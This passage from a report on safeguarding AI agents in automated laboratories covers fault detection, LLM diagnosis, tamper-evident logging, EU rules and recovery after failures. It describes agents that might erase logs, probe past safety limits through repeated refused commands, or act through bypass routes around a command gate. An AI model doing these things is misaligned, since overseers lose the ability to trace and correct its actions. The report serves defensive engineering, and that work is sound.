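In the last row, neither reading would trigger an alarm alone, but Q is 160 times its normal average.

Engineers usually compare such methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant from 1993 with a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper. In the data described by *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025), the simulator records 52 variables every three minutes and introduces one of 21 faults eight hours into each test run.

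Controllers make some of these faults hard to see. *FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a feed line lost supply pressure, the flow fell by 8.9% while the controller's demand for feed rose by 13.1%. The rise in demand shows that the controller was acting to offset the drop. For this reason, *OperAItor* includes the controllers' outputs among the 42 quantities it monitors in its simulated plant. It confirms a fault only after three consecutive abnormal samples, taken half a minute apart.

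Khan and colleagues monitored only the T² statistic and waited for six abnormal samples. They detected 11 of the 15 faults with known causes. One of the four they missed was a sudden change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, which the controller can counter by changing the flow. They estimated the chance of a false alarm at one in a trillion. This assumes that the six samples are independent, but they are taken only three minutes apart, so one passing disturbance can affect all six.

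Results also vary widely with the test. In *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025), ten copies of the plant ran together, with a fault in only one, and PCA detected none of the faults. Methods that allow for nonlinear relationships did better. On the ordinary benchmark, *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.896 for a newer method.

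Such scores are a poor guide to real plants. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) notes that simulated data are much better behaved than real process data. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) cites a comparison of 30 methods in which average scores on two real pilot plants were far below those usually published for the simulator. No method was consistently best, so an owner has little reason to choose a complicated one before trying PCA.

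The monitor learns what is normal from past operation, but an agent may try recipes that nobody has run before, so every new setpoint can trigger an alarm. Retraining the monitor on the agent's runs would remove these alarms, but it would also make the monitor classify any side effects of those runs as normal. It is safer to subtract the changes predicted for the new recipe from the measurements and monitor the remainder.

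### What language models add to a diagnosis

T² and Q show that something is wrong, and software can rank the variables that contributed most, but neither step identifies the cause. Khan and colleagues gave two 2024 language models the six top-ranked variables, a description of the plant, and a list of 15 possible causes. GPT-4o included the true cause, or one that the data couldn't distinguish from it, among its top three for 7 of the 11 detected faults, and the reasoning model o1-preview did so for 9.

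The errors could be very convincing. When the temperature of one feed varied at random, o1-preview blamed a slow decline in the reaction and gave a chain of causes that accounted for all six variables it had been given, though none was directly related to the true cause. A coherent explanation is therefore weak evidence for a diagnosis unless it also predicts a reading that nobody has checked yet.

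Another approach is to let the language model call specialized diagnostic software. Liang and Sin (2026), in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, tested ten models this way. The best models scored only about 0.83 for accuracy, even when they followed every rule for using the tools, because they could only report what the tools found. The score gives half credit when the true fault appears only as an alternative.

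Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested whether a language model improves on specialized diagnostic software. Seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed 150 Tennessee Eastman runs, 25 for each of five faults and 25 of normal operation. They then diagnosed the runs again, this time given a simple statistical classifier's prediction.

| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy |
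|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
| Language models shown the classifier's answer | 77.4% |
| Classifier alone | 83.3% |
| Always choosing whichever of the two was right | 92.8% |

The models mostly failed by rejecting good advice from the classifier. They kept a wrong answer in 140 of the 295 cases where only the classifier was right, but gave up a correct answer in just 15 of the 99 cases where only the model was right. Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted a correction, while Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of them, good or bad. Telling the models to weigh both sources didn't help, and reminding them of their own earlier answer lowered accuracy to 72.2%.

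The prompt described the classifier's answer as a prior rather than physical evidence, which may have made the models more likely to dismiss it. Kim also chose a classifier that made enough mistakes to study. It called 14 of the 25 normal runs faulty, and the models often rejected those false alarms. That false alarm rate would be intolerable in a plant that runs normally nearly all the time.

An owner could respond to disagreement by measuring something else. The agent can propose which reading would resolve it, but shouldn't be able to clear the alarm.

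### Watching the room with Chemist Eye

Process instruments don't cover side effects that involve people or the room. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors a robot laboratory at the University of Liverpool. The system uses colour and depth cameras to check for people without lab coats and people who may have collapsed. Infrared cameras measure temperature at chosen places, such as a hotplate. When the system finds a hazard, it can alert staff and use a vision-language model to choose where to send the laboratory's three mobile robots.

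The published paper reports 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for decisions. An earlier preprint by Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported 97% for spotting hazards and described the tests. The team replayed recordings from the laboratory, so no person or robot was at risk. For the lab-coat test, they sorted 2,000 images by hand and compared four ways of questioning two small open models. Accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 97.5%, depending on the model and the wording. To simulate accidents, a volunteer knelt or crawled on the floor. The best combination scored 97% and took 6.7 seconds per answer.

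The team placed a simulated accident or fire on a map and asked each model to choose positions for the robots, usually ten times per condition. The 95% figure is an average of the best results, in which an ordinary software filter had already removed every position too close to the hazard. When the models had to choose from all valid positions, LLaVA-7B succeeded in 3 of 20 fire trials. Across all fire trials, the two models succeeded in 64 of 120. Most of the safety in the best condition came from the filter, which doesn't need a language model.

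Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that these models can't yet be trusted with safety decisions but are promising for alerting people. The fire alarm is a simple temperature limit, set to 55 °C in the tests. If it monitored the example vessel, it would sound during every successful run at 80 °C, so the limit has to be based on the changes predicted for the job.

### Effects that no single device shows

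Devices can also disturb each other through shared supplies. A common case is two temperature controllers that draw on one cooling-water pipe. When one opens its valve, the pressure drops and the other receives less water, so the other opens its own valve and reduces the flow to the first. Both temperatures may start to swing, although either controller would be steady alone. Software can detect this by checking whether the two temperatures swing with the same period.

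Shared supplies can also run short gradually. If a chiller that can remove 600 watts serves three vessels that need 260, 200 and 200 watts, demand exceeds capacity by 60 watts, which warms 20 litres of circulating water by about 2.6 °C an hour. Each vessel would pass its own checks for some time, and then all three would lose cooling capacity together. The temperature of the supply water gives a much earlier warning than the checks on any vessel. Chen and colleagues note that shared equipment couples experiments that look separate, so compressed air, vacuum and electrical power supplies also need monitoring.

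Contamination may harm someone else's experiment. If a pipette carries over one part in 10,000 from a sample with a million copies of a DNA sequence, the next sample receives about 100 copies, which can make a negative sample test positive in qPCR. A blank would reveal this carryover if placed directly after the strongest sample, but not at the start of the plate.

Wear builds up from commands that are individually harmless. A valve rated for 100,000 cycles lasts for years in a process that uses it a few dozen times a day. An agent that switches it every ten seconds to hold a temperature more tightly will reach that limit in under 12 days. Software should count the cycles and track how long the valve takes to open. A cumulative-sum test on the opening time can detect that a valve is starting to stick before it fails.

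### Placing sensors where the hazards are

None of these methods can raise an alarm about a quantity that nobody measures. PCA finds unexpected combinations only among the readings it receives. At Texas City, no level instrument covered the upper 49 metres of the tower.

Sensor placement should therefore follow from the hazard analysis. For each hazard, the team asks what would change first, which sensor would register it, and whether the warning would come soon enough to act. For the example vessel, part of the result might be:

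| Hazard | Early sign | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Reagent leaks under the bench | Liquid in the tray | Moisture sensor in the tray |
| Cooling water stops | Flow in the jacket falls | Flow meter on the jacket |
| Flammable vapour escapes | Vapour near the seal | Gas detector |
| Stirrer bearing wears out | Motor current creeps up over weeks | Current meter |

If no sensor can give a timely warning, the owner can remove the hazard, have a person inspect the equipment, or not let the agent perform that operation.

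A sensor also has to be sensitive enough. The mass balance with an uncertainty of 0.77 kg/h cannot realistically detect a vapour leak of 10 grams an hour, though that may be enough to form a flammable pocket in a closed cabinet. A well-placed gas detector can. Most solvent vapours are heavier than air, so a detector on the ceiling could miss vapour that has already spread across the floor.

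## Recording what was commanded and what happened

To trace a delayed leak back to the command that caused it, an investigator needs records that settle five questions about any action:

- Who or what authorized it?
- What exactly did the software send to the device?
- What did the device do?
- What did the sensors show before and afterwards?
- Which software versions, limits and calibrations applied at the time?

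If each record names the balance used and its calibration, a laboratory that discovers in December that its balance has read 2% high since October can list the affected doses and correct them. Xu and colleagues also count a specimen's lineage, meaning the earlier samples and bottles it came from, as part of the evidence for a scientific claim. With lineage records, a laboratory that finds a contaminated bottle can trace everything made from it.

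### What an agent's transcript can prove

The transcript of an agent's session contains the agent's instructions, the text it wrote, the commands it requested and the replies it received. It is good evidence of what the agent wrote. But a sentence such as "I added 50 mL and confirmed the weight" shows only that the model produced those words, so evidence of the weight has to come from the balance.

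Agents also lose track of their own work. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent in the Duke trapped-ion experiments carried its goal and progress between sessions in text files, because no single session could hold a whole campaign. A mistake in such a file becomes the next session's starting point. The human operator also spotted artifacts in some curve fits that would have made the ion's quantum state appear to last longer than it did. Checking a fit this way requires the raw measurements. *La Agente Óptima* cites a search for catalysts in which a language model made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught.

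A transcript is more useful for finding out why an agent acted, although the reason a model gives may not be what drove its choice. *La Agente Óptima* partly solves this problem by using a separate optimization service to suggest most experiments. For each suggestion, the service stores the scoring formula, the score, the predicted result and the uncertainty, so anyone can check those numbers against the data. When the agent proposes an experiment directly, the only evidence of its reasons is its own explanation.

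### Historians, journals and event recorders

Process plants keep three kinds of record that don't depend on anyone's account of events.

A historian is a database of continuous measurements, such as the vessel's temperature every second. It's the place to look for slow changes, like a valve that takes longer to open each month.

An alarm and event journal stores discrete events, such as an alarm, an operator's acknowledgment of it, or a setpoint change from 80 to 75 °C. It shows what people and software did and when they could have known about a problem.

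A sequence-of-events recorder monitors switches and relays and timestamps each change to the millisecond. When a plant trips, dozens of valves and breakers can move within a second. The recorder shows which moved first, and that often points to the cause. A data historian that samples once a second can't show this order.

Few laboratories own all three. For one vessel, a small database and a log file can do the same job, as long as the readings come straight from the instruments and not through the agent.

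### How compression erases a brief fault

Data historians save space by discarding readings that seem to add nothing. AVEVA, which makes the PI historian, describes a first filter that ignores any value close enough to the last one reported. A second filter, swinging-door compression, roughly works by drawing a straight line from the last stored value to the newest reading. If the line passes within a set deviation of every reading in between, the software stores nothing new. Otherwise it stores the previous reading and starts again from there.

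For temperatures, AVEVA suggests a deviation of 1 or 2 degrees. Suppose the engineer picks 2 °C and a clogged line delivers 30 mL of the vessel's reagent, more than half the dose. The liquid cools by 1.7 °C before the heater restores it, so the archive shows a flat line at 80 °C. An investigator who knows that a dose should cause a dip would wrongly conclude that no reagent arrived. With a deviation of 1 °C, the archive would have recorded the dip.

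Large faults can also go unrecorded if they are short. The same historian has a setting for the minimum time between stored values, which AVEVA advises leaving at zero when the first filter is on. If someone sets it to 30 seconds and the cooling water stops for ten seconds soon after a value is stored, the historian may not record the interruption.

Compression also removes the small fluctuations that distinguish a working probe from a frozen one, so software has to test for frozen values before the data reach the archive. Another historian keeps only the first sample in a run marked as bad quality, according to GE Vernova's *About Collector and Archive Compression*. This usually loses little, because the next good sample shows when the run ended.

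The simplest remedy is to turn off compression for the measurements used to judge whether an agent's actions succeeded. AVEVA allows this for each signal separately. A signal recorded once per second at 16 bytes per reading takes up about half a gigabyte a year, so a laboratory with 20 signals has no reason to compress them.

### A clock that is two seconds fast

Combining several records works only if their clocks agree. In the invented log below, the controller's clock is right and the clock on the agent's computer is two seconds fast.

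| Event | Stamped by | Logged time | True time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-water flow falls to zero | Controller | 14:02:10.5 | 14:02:10.5 |
| Interlock stops the reagent pump | Controller | 14:02:10.7 | 14:02:10.7 |
| Agent commands the cooling valve to close | Agent's computer | 14:02:11.3 | 14:02:09.3 |

The agent closed the valve and cut off the water, but the logged times put the loss of water first. An investigator who trusted the log would think the supply had failed and the agent had then closed the valve, perhaps as a precaution. They would send a plumber and leave the agent running.

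Computers usually correct their clocks with the Network Time Protocol. The agent's computer notes the time t₁ when it sends a request to a time server. The server notes when the request arrives (t₂) and when it replies (t₃), and the computer notes when the reply comes back (t₄). The correction is

((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2.

If the four readings are 11.000, 9.010, 9.011 and 11.021 seconds, the correction is −2.000 seconds. The formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If they don't, the error can reach 10 milliseconds here, half the total travel time. The order of two events 5 milliseconds apart would then be uncertain, so the log should also record how accurate each clock was.

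Power grids need more accurate timing than that. After the blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, investigators had to work through thousands of entries to establish the order of events, many of them from recorders with unsynchronized clocks. North American rules now require recorders at important substations to stay within two milliseconds of standard time. Satellite receivers and the Precision Time Protocol, a more accurate alternative to the Network Time Protocol, can both meet this requirement.

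Some precautions take very little effort. Logs should use universal time, because local time repeats an hour every autumn in many countries. Each device should also number its entries, so that their order is still clear even if someone sets its clock back.

A unique identifier on each command helps even more. If the valve's controller logs "closed by command 416", the order of events is clear whatever the clocks show. One of the two laboratory platforms in *La Agente Óptima* lacked such identifiers. Its shared message channels couldn't match a reply to its request, so the system had to run experiments one at a time to avoid assigning a result to the wrong sample.

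### The record of one action

For the 50 mL dose, a complete record might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Action 417, part of job 52 |
| Requester | Agent 3, with its model and prompt versions |
| Authorization | Automatic check against version 12 of the limits |
| Material | Sample S-118 in vessel 2, reagent bottle B-77, both barcodes scanned at 14:18 |
| Command | Dispense 50 mL at 1 mL per second, sent at 14:20:00.1 |
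| Driver's response | Accepted |
| Device's report | Valve opened at 14:20:00.6 and closed at 14:20:51.0 |
| Measurements | Balance at 4,212.0 g before, 4,262.1 g after 60 and 90 seconds, with a link to the raw readings |
| Versions and calibrations | Driver 2.3, success rule 5, balance calibrated on 3 November |
| Clock accuracy | Within 10 milliseconds |
| Overrides | None |
| Verdict | Success |

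If the dose belongs to an experiment, the record should also link to the trial's outcome, such as a valid negative result or an execution failure.

Writing "None" under overrides is different from leaving the field empty, which could mean that nobody checked. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey of published laboratories. If a paper doesn't report a capability, they class it as unrecorded, not absent.

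The log should also include each refused command, the rule that stopped it, and the values that broke the rule. Although a single refusal is usually a mistake, many refusals for values just above the same limit suggest that the agent is searching for a way past the limit or that the limit is wrong. A log of only completed actions would not show this pattern. *Safe-SDL* likewise proposes fully logging every action that its safety checks abort.

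For an override, the record should name the person, the limit, the reason and the time the limit takes effect again. Without an end time, an override meant for an afternoon's maintenance can stay on for months.

Human approvals are harder to record well. *La Agente Óptima* requires a technician to log in and certify the layout of the vials before chemistry can begin on its other platform. The certificate shows who vouched for the layout, but a photograph of the vials would let someone check it later. The record of an on-screen approval should include what the screen showed, since a person who saw only "dispense reagent" did not knowingly approve 500 mL. At Duke, a human approval can cover several uses and persists between sessions, so the record of each use has to refer to the original approval. Otherwise a reader could mistake an approval given on Monday for a new one given on Thursday.

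*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out, and ordinary system logs don't record these problems.

### Logs the agent can't rewrite

An agent that can edit its log could erase the record of a failure, either deliberately or while tidying up files. An append-only log prevents this by accepting new entries but no changes or deletions. A separate system has to enforce this restriction, because an agent with administrator rights on the same computer could turn it off.

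Hash chaining makes tampering visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text changes at all. Each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ).

If someone alters entry 40, its code and all later codes no longer match. But a person or program that controls the whole file can alter entry 40 and recalculate everything after it in moments, so the owner has to copy the latest code regularly to somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a computer in another department. If the owner does this hourly, only entries written since the last copy can be changed without detection. The chain doesn't protect against an entry that was false when the software wrote it.

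The Duke apparatus keeps its log separate from the agent. The gate that checks the agent's commands also writes every execution call and authorization decision to an append-only log. The gate runs under its own account, and the agent can't use its connection to the gate to open a command shell or reach other programs. Wang and colleagues attacked the system on a second apparatus at the University of Maryland, using 1,932 test scripts and about 250 tests of its internal interfaces. None forged or erased the log.

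A log like this can still miss actions that bypass the gate. At Duke, a routine scan of the script folder could run a file written by the agent before anyone had reviewed it, and the developers kept a separate bypass tool during the first deployment. Actions taken by either route might not be logged. An owner can look for missing entries by comparing the log with the equipment's own counters. If the pump has turned 5,300 times and the logged commands account for 5,000, something other than those commands caused the remaining 300 turns.

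### What European law requires

Two European laws will soon require some of these records. The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* says the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system after it is on the market. The Act doesn't list the data to store, which depends on the system's purpose and risk assessment, according to the appliedAI Institute's *record keeping* guide. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law sets a different period, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Organizations that use such systems have a matching duty.

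These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The Omnibus also removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements, including on logs, to the Machinery Regulation. The regulation already has its own logging rules, which apply from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Some documents still give the original date of 14 January, which was officially corrected, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company.

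| Law | What the log must cover | Kept for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, listed uses such as critical infrastructure | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least 6 months | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products other than machinery | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least 6 months | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation, safety software | Interventions and the versions uploaded | 5 years after upload | 20 January 2027 |
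| Machinery Regulation, machines with self-evolving behaviour | Decisions of software-based safety systems | 1 year after collection | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, new rules for high-risk AI | To reflect the AI Act's requirements | Not yet set | By 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to build machines that collect evidence of any change to their software or configuration, legitimate or not, and that identify at all times the software they need to operate safely. The regulation exempts machinery built specially for temporary research use in a laboratory. This exemption probably covers many of the rigs that agents operate today, but not an off-the-shelf robot arm.

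It is less clear whether an agent is itself high-risk. Under the amended AI Act, software intended only to automate or optimize performance has no safety function. It can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, and an agent that heats a reactive mixture might meet that condition.

No current rule specifically requires proof that a dose arrived. A manufacturer could satisfy the Machinery Regulation with a complete history of software updates and no balance readings, so an owner who wants to investigate accidents needs to record more than the law requires.

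### Volume, privacy and alarm floods

Sensor readings take up little storage. Recording 10,000 signals every second without compression takes about 5 terabytes a year, while a single camera recording at 2 megabits per second produces nearly 8. A laboratory could keep a few minutes of video around each command and delete the rest after a week, unless an alarm sounds.

Video also shows who was in the room, and approval records show how quickly each person clicked "yes", which an employer might use to judge staff. Data protection law overrides the AI Act's retention period where the two conflict. A hash-chained log makes personal data harder to delete, because removing a name from an old entry breaks the chain. The designer can avoid this by logging a random number in place of each name and keeping the list that links numbers to names in a separate file that can be edited or deleted.

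Too many entries can also hide the one that matters. Under a common guideline, more than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood that one operator can't handle. Before the 1994 explosion at Milford Haven, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes. At Three Mile Island, the alarm printer fell more than two hours behind and at one point jammed, losing part of the record.

An agent that retries a refused command every second floods the journal with 3,600 entries an hour. The operator's screen can show these as one line with a count and the first and last times. It can also group the alarms caused by one trip under the first event. The journal should still keep every entry, because the software may have grouped them under the wrong cause.

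## Recovering from a failure: retry, hold, reverse or shut down

Records can wait until next week, but equipment that has just failed needs a decision within minutes. Suppose the reagent pump stops partway through the 50 mL dose, when the vessel has gained 23 g. Sending the same command again would bring the total to 73 mL, while giving up would leave a hot, partly reacted mixture. The right response depends on facts that an error message rarely contains, so it helps to establish them in a fixed order:

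1. Stabilize the equipment by moving it to the safe state that an engineer chose for this phase of the job.
2. Measure the actual state, including how much material moved and where it went.
3. Find the cause, and check whether it has gone away.
4. Ask whether another attempt would change the material.
5. Ask whether an inverse action exists, and whether it is still possible.
6. Work out how much time remains before the hazard grows and before the sample spoils.

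The first step should follow fixed rules, since the agent may need a minute to work out what happened. If there isn't enough time to answer the remaining questions, the equipment should shut down.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The cause has gone, and another attempt leaves the material no worse | A gripper missed a sealed tube |
| Hold | The safe state will last until a missing part or fact arrives | The reagent bottle ran out |
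| Reverse | An inverse action exists and its path is clear | A rack went into the wrong slot |
| Compensate | No inverse exists, but a new action can repair or contain the effect | Too much acid went in, and a base can neutralize it |
| Abort | The hazard is growing, or the material is already useless | A reaction is outrunning its cooling |
| Call a person | Nobody knows the state or cause, or the repair needs hands | Reagent is missing |

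These responses can overlap. For example, a hold often includes calling a person.

### A dose that stopped halfway

The same 23 g in the vessel can require quite different responses. In the table below, the flow meter also counted 23 mL unless the row lists another figure.

| Other evidence | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Pump motor overheated and has cooled, line pressure normal | A brief overload | Retry once, for the missing reagent only |
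| Reagent bottle empty | Someone loaded too little | Hold while a person refills the bottle and clears air from the line |
| Line pressure high | A clog | Hold and call a person, without pumping harder |
| Flow meter counted 50 mL | 27 mL went somewhere else | Call a person and add nothing |
| Stirrer stalled, so the interlock stopped the pump | A mechanical fault, perhaps with unmixed reagent in the vessel | Abort, keep the cooling on and leave the stirrer off |

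For the retry, the software should command a final weight rather than another volume. The vessel weighed 4,212.0 g at the start, so the target is 4,262.0 g. The command "fill to 4,262.0 g" is idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once, whereas sending "add 27 mL" twice would add 54 mL. However, if the tube has slipped out of the vessel, the pump will run until the bottle is empty, so the software also needs to cap the volume pumped at about 28 mL.

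A retry may still take too long. The specification allowed two minutes for the dose. If refilling the bottle takes 20 minutes, the first 23 mL will have been reacting without the rest for that time. The vessel may end up safe and with the right volume, but the laboratory will have run a different experiment from the one specified and should record an execution failure.

The stalled stirrer is the most dangerous case because restarting it could make all the unreacted reagent react at once. If a full dose can release 300 kilojoules, 23 mL can release 138 kilojoules, enough to warm the mixture by about 32 °C. Liquid at 80 °C could then reach 112 °C, past the danger point of 110 °C, while liquid at 40 °C would reach only 72 °C. Cooling the vessel before restarting the stirrer is therefore safer, but unstirred liquid cools slowly and unevenly, so both probes have to show that it has cooled.

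### Why undoing is rare

Few physical actions can be fully reversed. A robot can return a rack of chilled samples to its old slot if the slot is still empty, but the samples will have warmed up in the meantime. Closing a valve doesn't bring back the liquid that flowed through it. Separating two mixed liquids takes a new process, such as distillation.

Database designers faced a milder version of this problem. An ordinary transaction either completes or leaves the stored data as if it had never run. That works badly for a job lasting hours, because the job would lock other users out of its records. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job, which they called a saga, into short steps T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Each step has a compensating step C₁, C₂, C₃. If the job fails after its third step, the software has run T₁, T₂ and T₃, so it then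 runs

C₃, C₂, C₁.

A compensating step doesn't undo everything the original action caused. Cancelling an airline booking frees the seat but doesn't bring back a customer who found the flight full an hour earlier. In a laboratory, a compensating step leaves more of the original action's effects in place.

| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the plate reader | Release it | Nothing |
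| Take a plate out of the incubator | Put it back | Several minutes at room temperature |
| Heat the liquid to 80 °C | Cool it | Whatever the heat did |
| Add the reagent | Dilute, neutralize or discard | More volume or waste, and perhaps no experiment |

Compensating actions can also violate operating limits. Suppose the pump delivers 60 mL of reagent instead of 50. Restoring the original proportions would take another 200 mL of the starting liquid, bringing the total to 1.26 litres, above the vessel's 1.2-litre limit. If the extra liquid is at 20 °C, it would also cool the mixture to about 70 °C, below the range in which the interlock allows dosing. A compensating action therefore has to pass the same checks as any other command.

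In their 1993 textbook on transactions, Jim Gray and Andreas Reuter classify drilling a hole as a "real" action, which software can't undo. The usual remedy is to postpone such actions until everything else has succeeded. For the vessel, this means checking the bottle's label and contents, the balance, the stirrer and the cooling flow before the first drop goes in.

### What rollback means in Safe-SDL

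*Safe-SDL* describes a six-phase, transaction-like sequence called CRUTD, in which a failure triggers "appropriate rollback". The appropriate rollback depends on how far the operation got.

| Phase | What happens | What rollback can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The system logs the request and the agent's reasoning | Withdraw the request |
| Read | The system locks the equipment and records all relevant sensor readings | Release the lock |
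| Undergo | A digital twin simulates the whole path to the new state | Discard the simulation |
| Test | The system checks that path against the limits | Refuse the request and let the agent replan |
| Do | The equipment acts, and the system aborts if readings stray far from the prediction | Move to a safe state, then hold or compensate |
| Confirm | The system compares the result with the target | The same, perhaps with the full dose in the vessel |

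Failures in the first four phases are easy to recover from because the equipment hasn't acted yet and there is nothing to undo. *Safe-SDL* illustrates this with an agent that wants to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the system refuses, and the agent proposes adding it in drops over 30 minutes instead.

Once the pump has started, the readings from the Read phase describe an earlier state of the vessel that no command can restore. Software that treats those readings as current after an abort would plan the next job as if the vessel still held a litre of clean liquid. It could also release the lock, as a database normally does after a rollback, and let another agent start work in a vessel containing 23 mL of reagent. After a physical abort, the lock should stay on until a person or measurements have established what the vessel contains.

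The Confirm phase can also pass when it should fail. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. Mass spectrometry didn't distinguish the two, so the system continued with the next reactions and ended up with a complex mixture. An error like this uses up more material the longer it goes undetected. The laboratory then added a second method, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which can tell such compounds apart.

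### Bubbles and a misplaced rack

A retry can make a failure worse if it changes the material, as happened in Genentech's trial with Claude. During a routine measurement of protein concentration, bubbles in a thick protein solution caused an error. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, the agent retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Researchers had to explain the physical cause and tell it to move to a clean well and mix less. The agent followed that advice for the rest of the run.

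Retrying is sensible in software, where a failed network request usually leaves nothing behind. In a hypothetical case where each attempt succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, three attempts all fail only once in 1,000 cases. But failures are not independent when an attempt disturbs the sample. If each failure adds bubbles, so that the second attempt succeeds 40% of the time and the third 10%, all three fail in 5.4% of cases, 54 times as often, and leave the sample full of foam. QuEra's program for recovering a laser could retry more freely because a failed attempt did no lasting harm.

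A new session with the agent might start without the researchers' explanation, so the laboratory could add a fixed rule that blocks further mixing in a well after a bubble error and allows one attempt in a clean well. That attempt uses more of the sample, so the rule should also require a check of how much is left.

Tetsuwan Scientific's system handled bubbles better, but with human help. After a camera detected bubbles in a reagent tube, the system sealed the plate and sent a Slack message asking an operator to carry it to a centrifuge. The operator brought it back after it had spun. The same blog essay notes that Anthropic's account describes the agent finding the centrifuge on the network and sending it commands, but omits the operator.

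Having a person carry out physical steps is a good design, but the time budget must allow for delays when the operator is unavailable, such as during lunch. The system also has to check the person's work, for example by scanning the plate's barcode and confirming its orientation when it comes back.

Automata's system recovered from a misplaced tube rack without physical help from a person. Scheduling software assessed Claude's proposal, and after the robot had moved the rack, the software checked a camera again before clearing the error and continuing. Automata says a user must still fix some problems, such as a wrongly arranged liquid-handling deck or a room too hot for the incubator to hold its temperature. In those cases, the system only identifies the cause.

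A misplaced rack is one of the easiest failures to repair, since the robot can move it again and the tubes may be unharmed. But the camera confirms only where the rack is. If the samples should have been refrigerated, the software also has to calculate how long they were out of the refrigerator. Automata describes one demonstration and gives no success rate.

### Checks before resuming

The best measurements of recovery on real laboratory hardware come from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BioAgent*. Their two-armed robot handles plates, tubes and pipettes. It has two tasks, which are adding a liquid to a plate and loading the plate into an incubator (20 operations), and washing a plate (31 operations).

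After a failure, the system retries only if the operation's starting conditions still hold, the partial effects of the failed attempt allow another, and the retry limit has not been reached. Otherwise it tries to restore the starting conditions using skills it already has. For example, a robot that fails to tighten a cap can try again if the tube is still in position, but if the tube has shifted, the robot repositions it first. If a safe recovery needs a skill the robot lacks, the run ends.

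Before resuming, the system checks that the recovery worked, that the next operation can start, and that the sample, container, liquid and timing are within their limits. The timing check is needed for cases like a half-finished dose, where the robot could easily repeat the movement but the experiment might no longer be valid.

| Task | Successful runs without recovery | Successful runs with recovery |
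|---|---|---|
| Loading a plate, 20 operations | 27 of 50 (54%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Washing a plate, 31 operations | 20 of 50 (40%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

Neither gain alone is large enough to rule out chance, but a separate set of runs also showed improvement. Out of 40 plate-loading runs, 20 succeeded without recovery, 22 with retries alone, and 26 when the robot could also restore starting conditions. For plate washing, the figures were 14, 19 and 21.

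With recovery, 24 of those 40 washing runs completed all 31 operations, but three of the 24 failed the final checks, so a robot can recover from failures, finish a protocol and still have a bad plate. Across both tasks, 33 of the 80 runs with full recovery failed, 16 mainly because of poor alignment or contact and nine because of the state of the liquid.

### Planning a route back to normal operation

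Most of the robot's recoveries took one or two steps. A plant may need a longer sequence, such as closing a feed valve, draining a tank and restarting a pump. Engineers often describe the permitted sequences with a finite state machine, which lists the plant's possible states and the allowed moves between them. For example, "filling" may lead to "holding" or "draining" but not directly to "heating".

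*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) tested whether language models can find a route from a fault state to normal operation. One agent proposed a sequence of states, a second followed it through the state machine, and a third reported any forbidden move. If there was one, a fourth revised the prompt and the cycle repeated, up to five times.

They generated 20 random machines of each size. The paper's abstract gives the total as 180, but its tables list ten sizes, which makes 200. In the table below, "first try" is the share of machines for which the first proposed route was valid.

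| States | Allowed moves | GPT-4o, first try | GPT-4o mini, first try | Llama 3.2, first try | Llama 3.2, after up to five corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| 4 | 6 | 95% | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 95% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 6 | 15 | 90% | 80% | 55% | 65% |
| 6 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 45 | 90% | 95% | 50% | 70% |
| 12 | 66 | 95% | 85% | 25% | 40% |
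| 15 | 105 | 90% | 80% | 25% | 45% |
| 20 | 190 | 95% | 90% | 25% | 30% |
| 25 | 300 | 80% | 85% | 25% | 30% |

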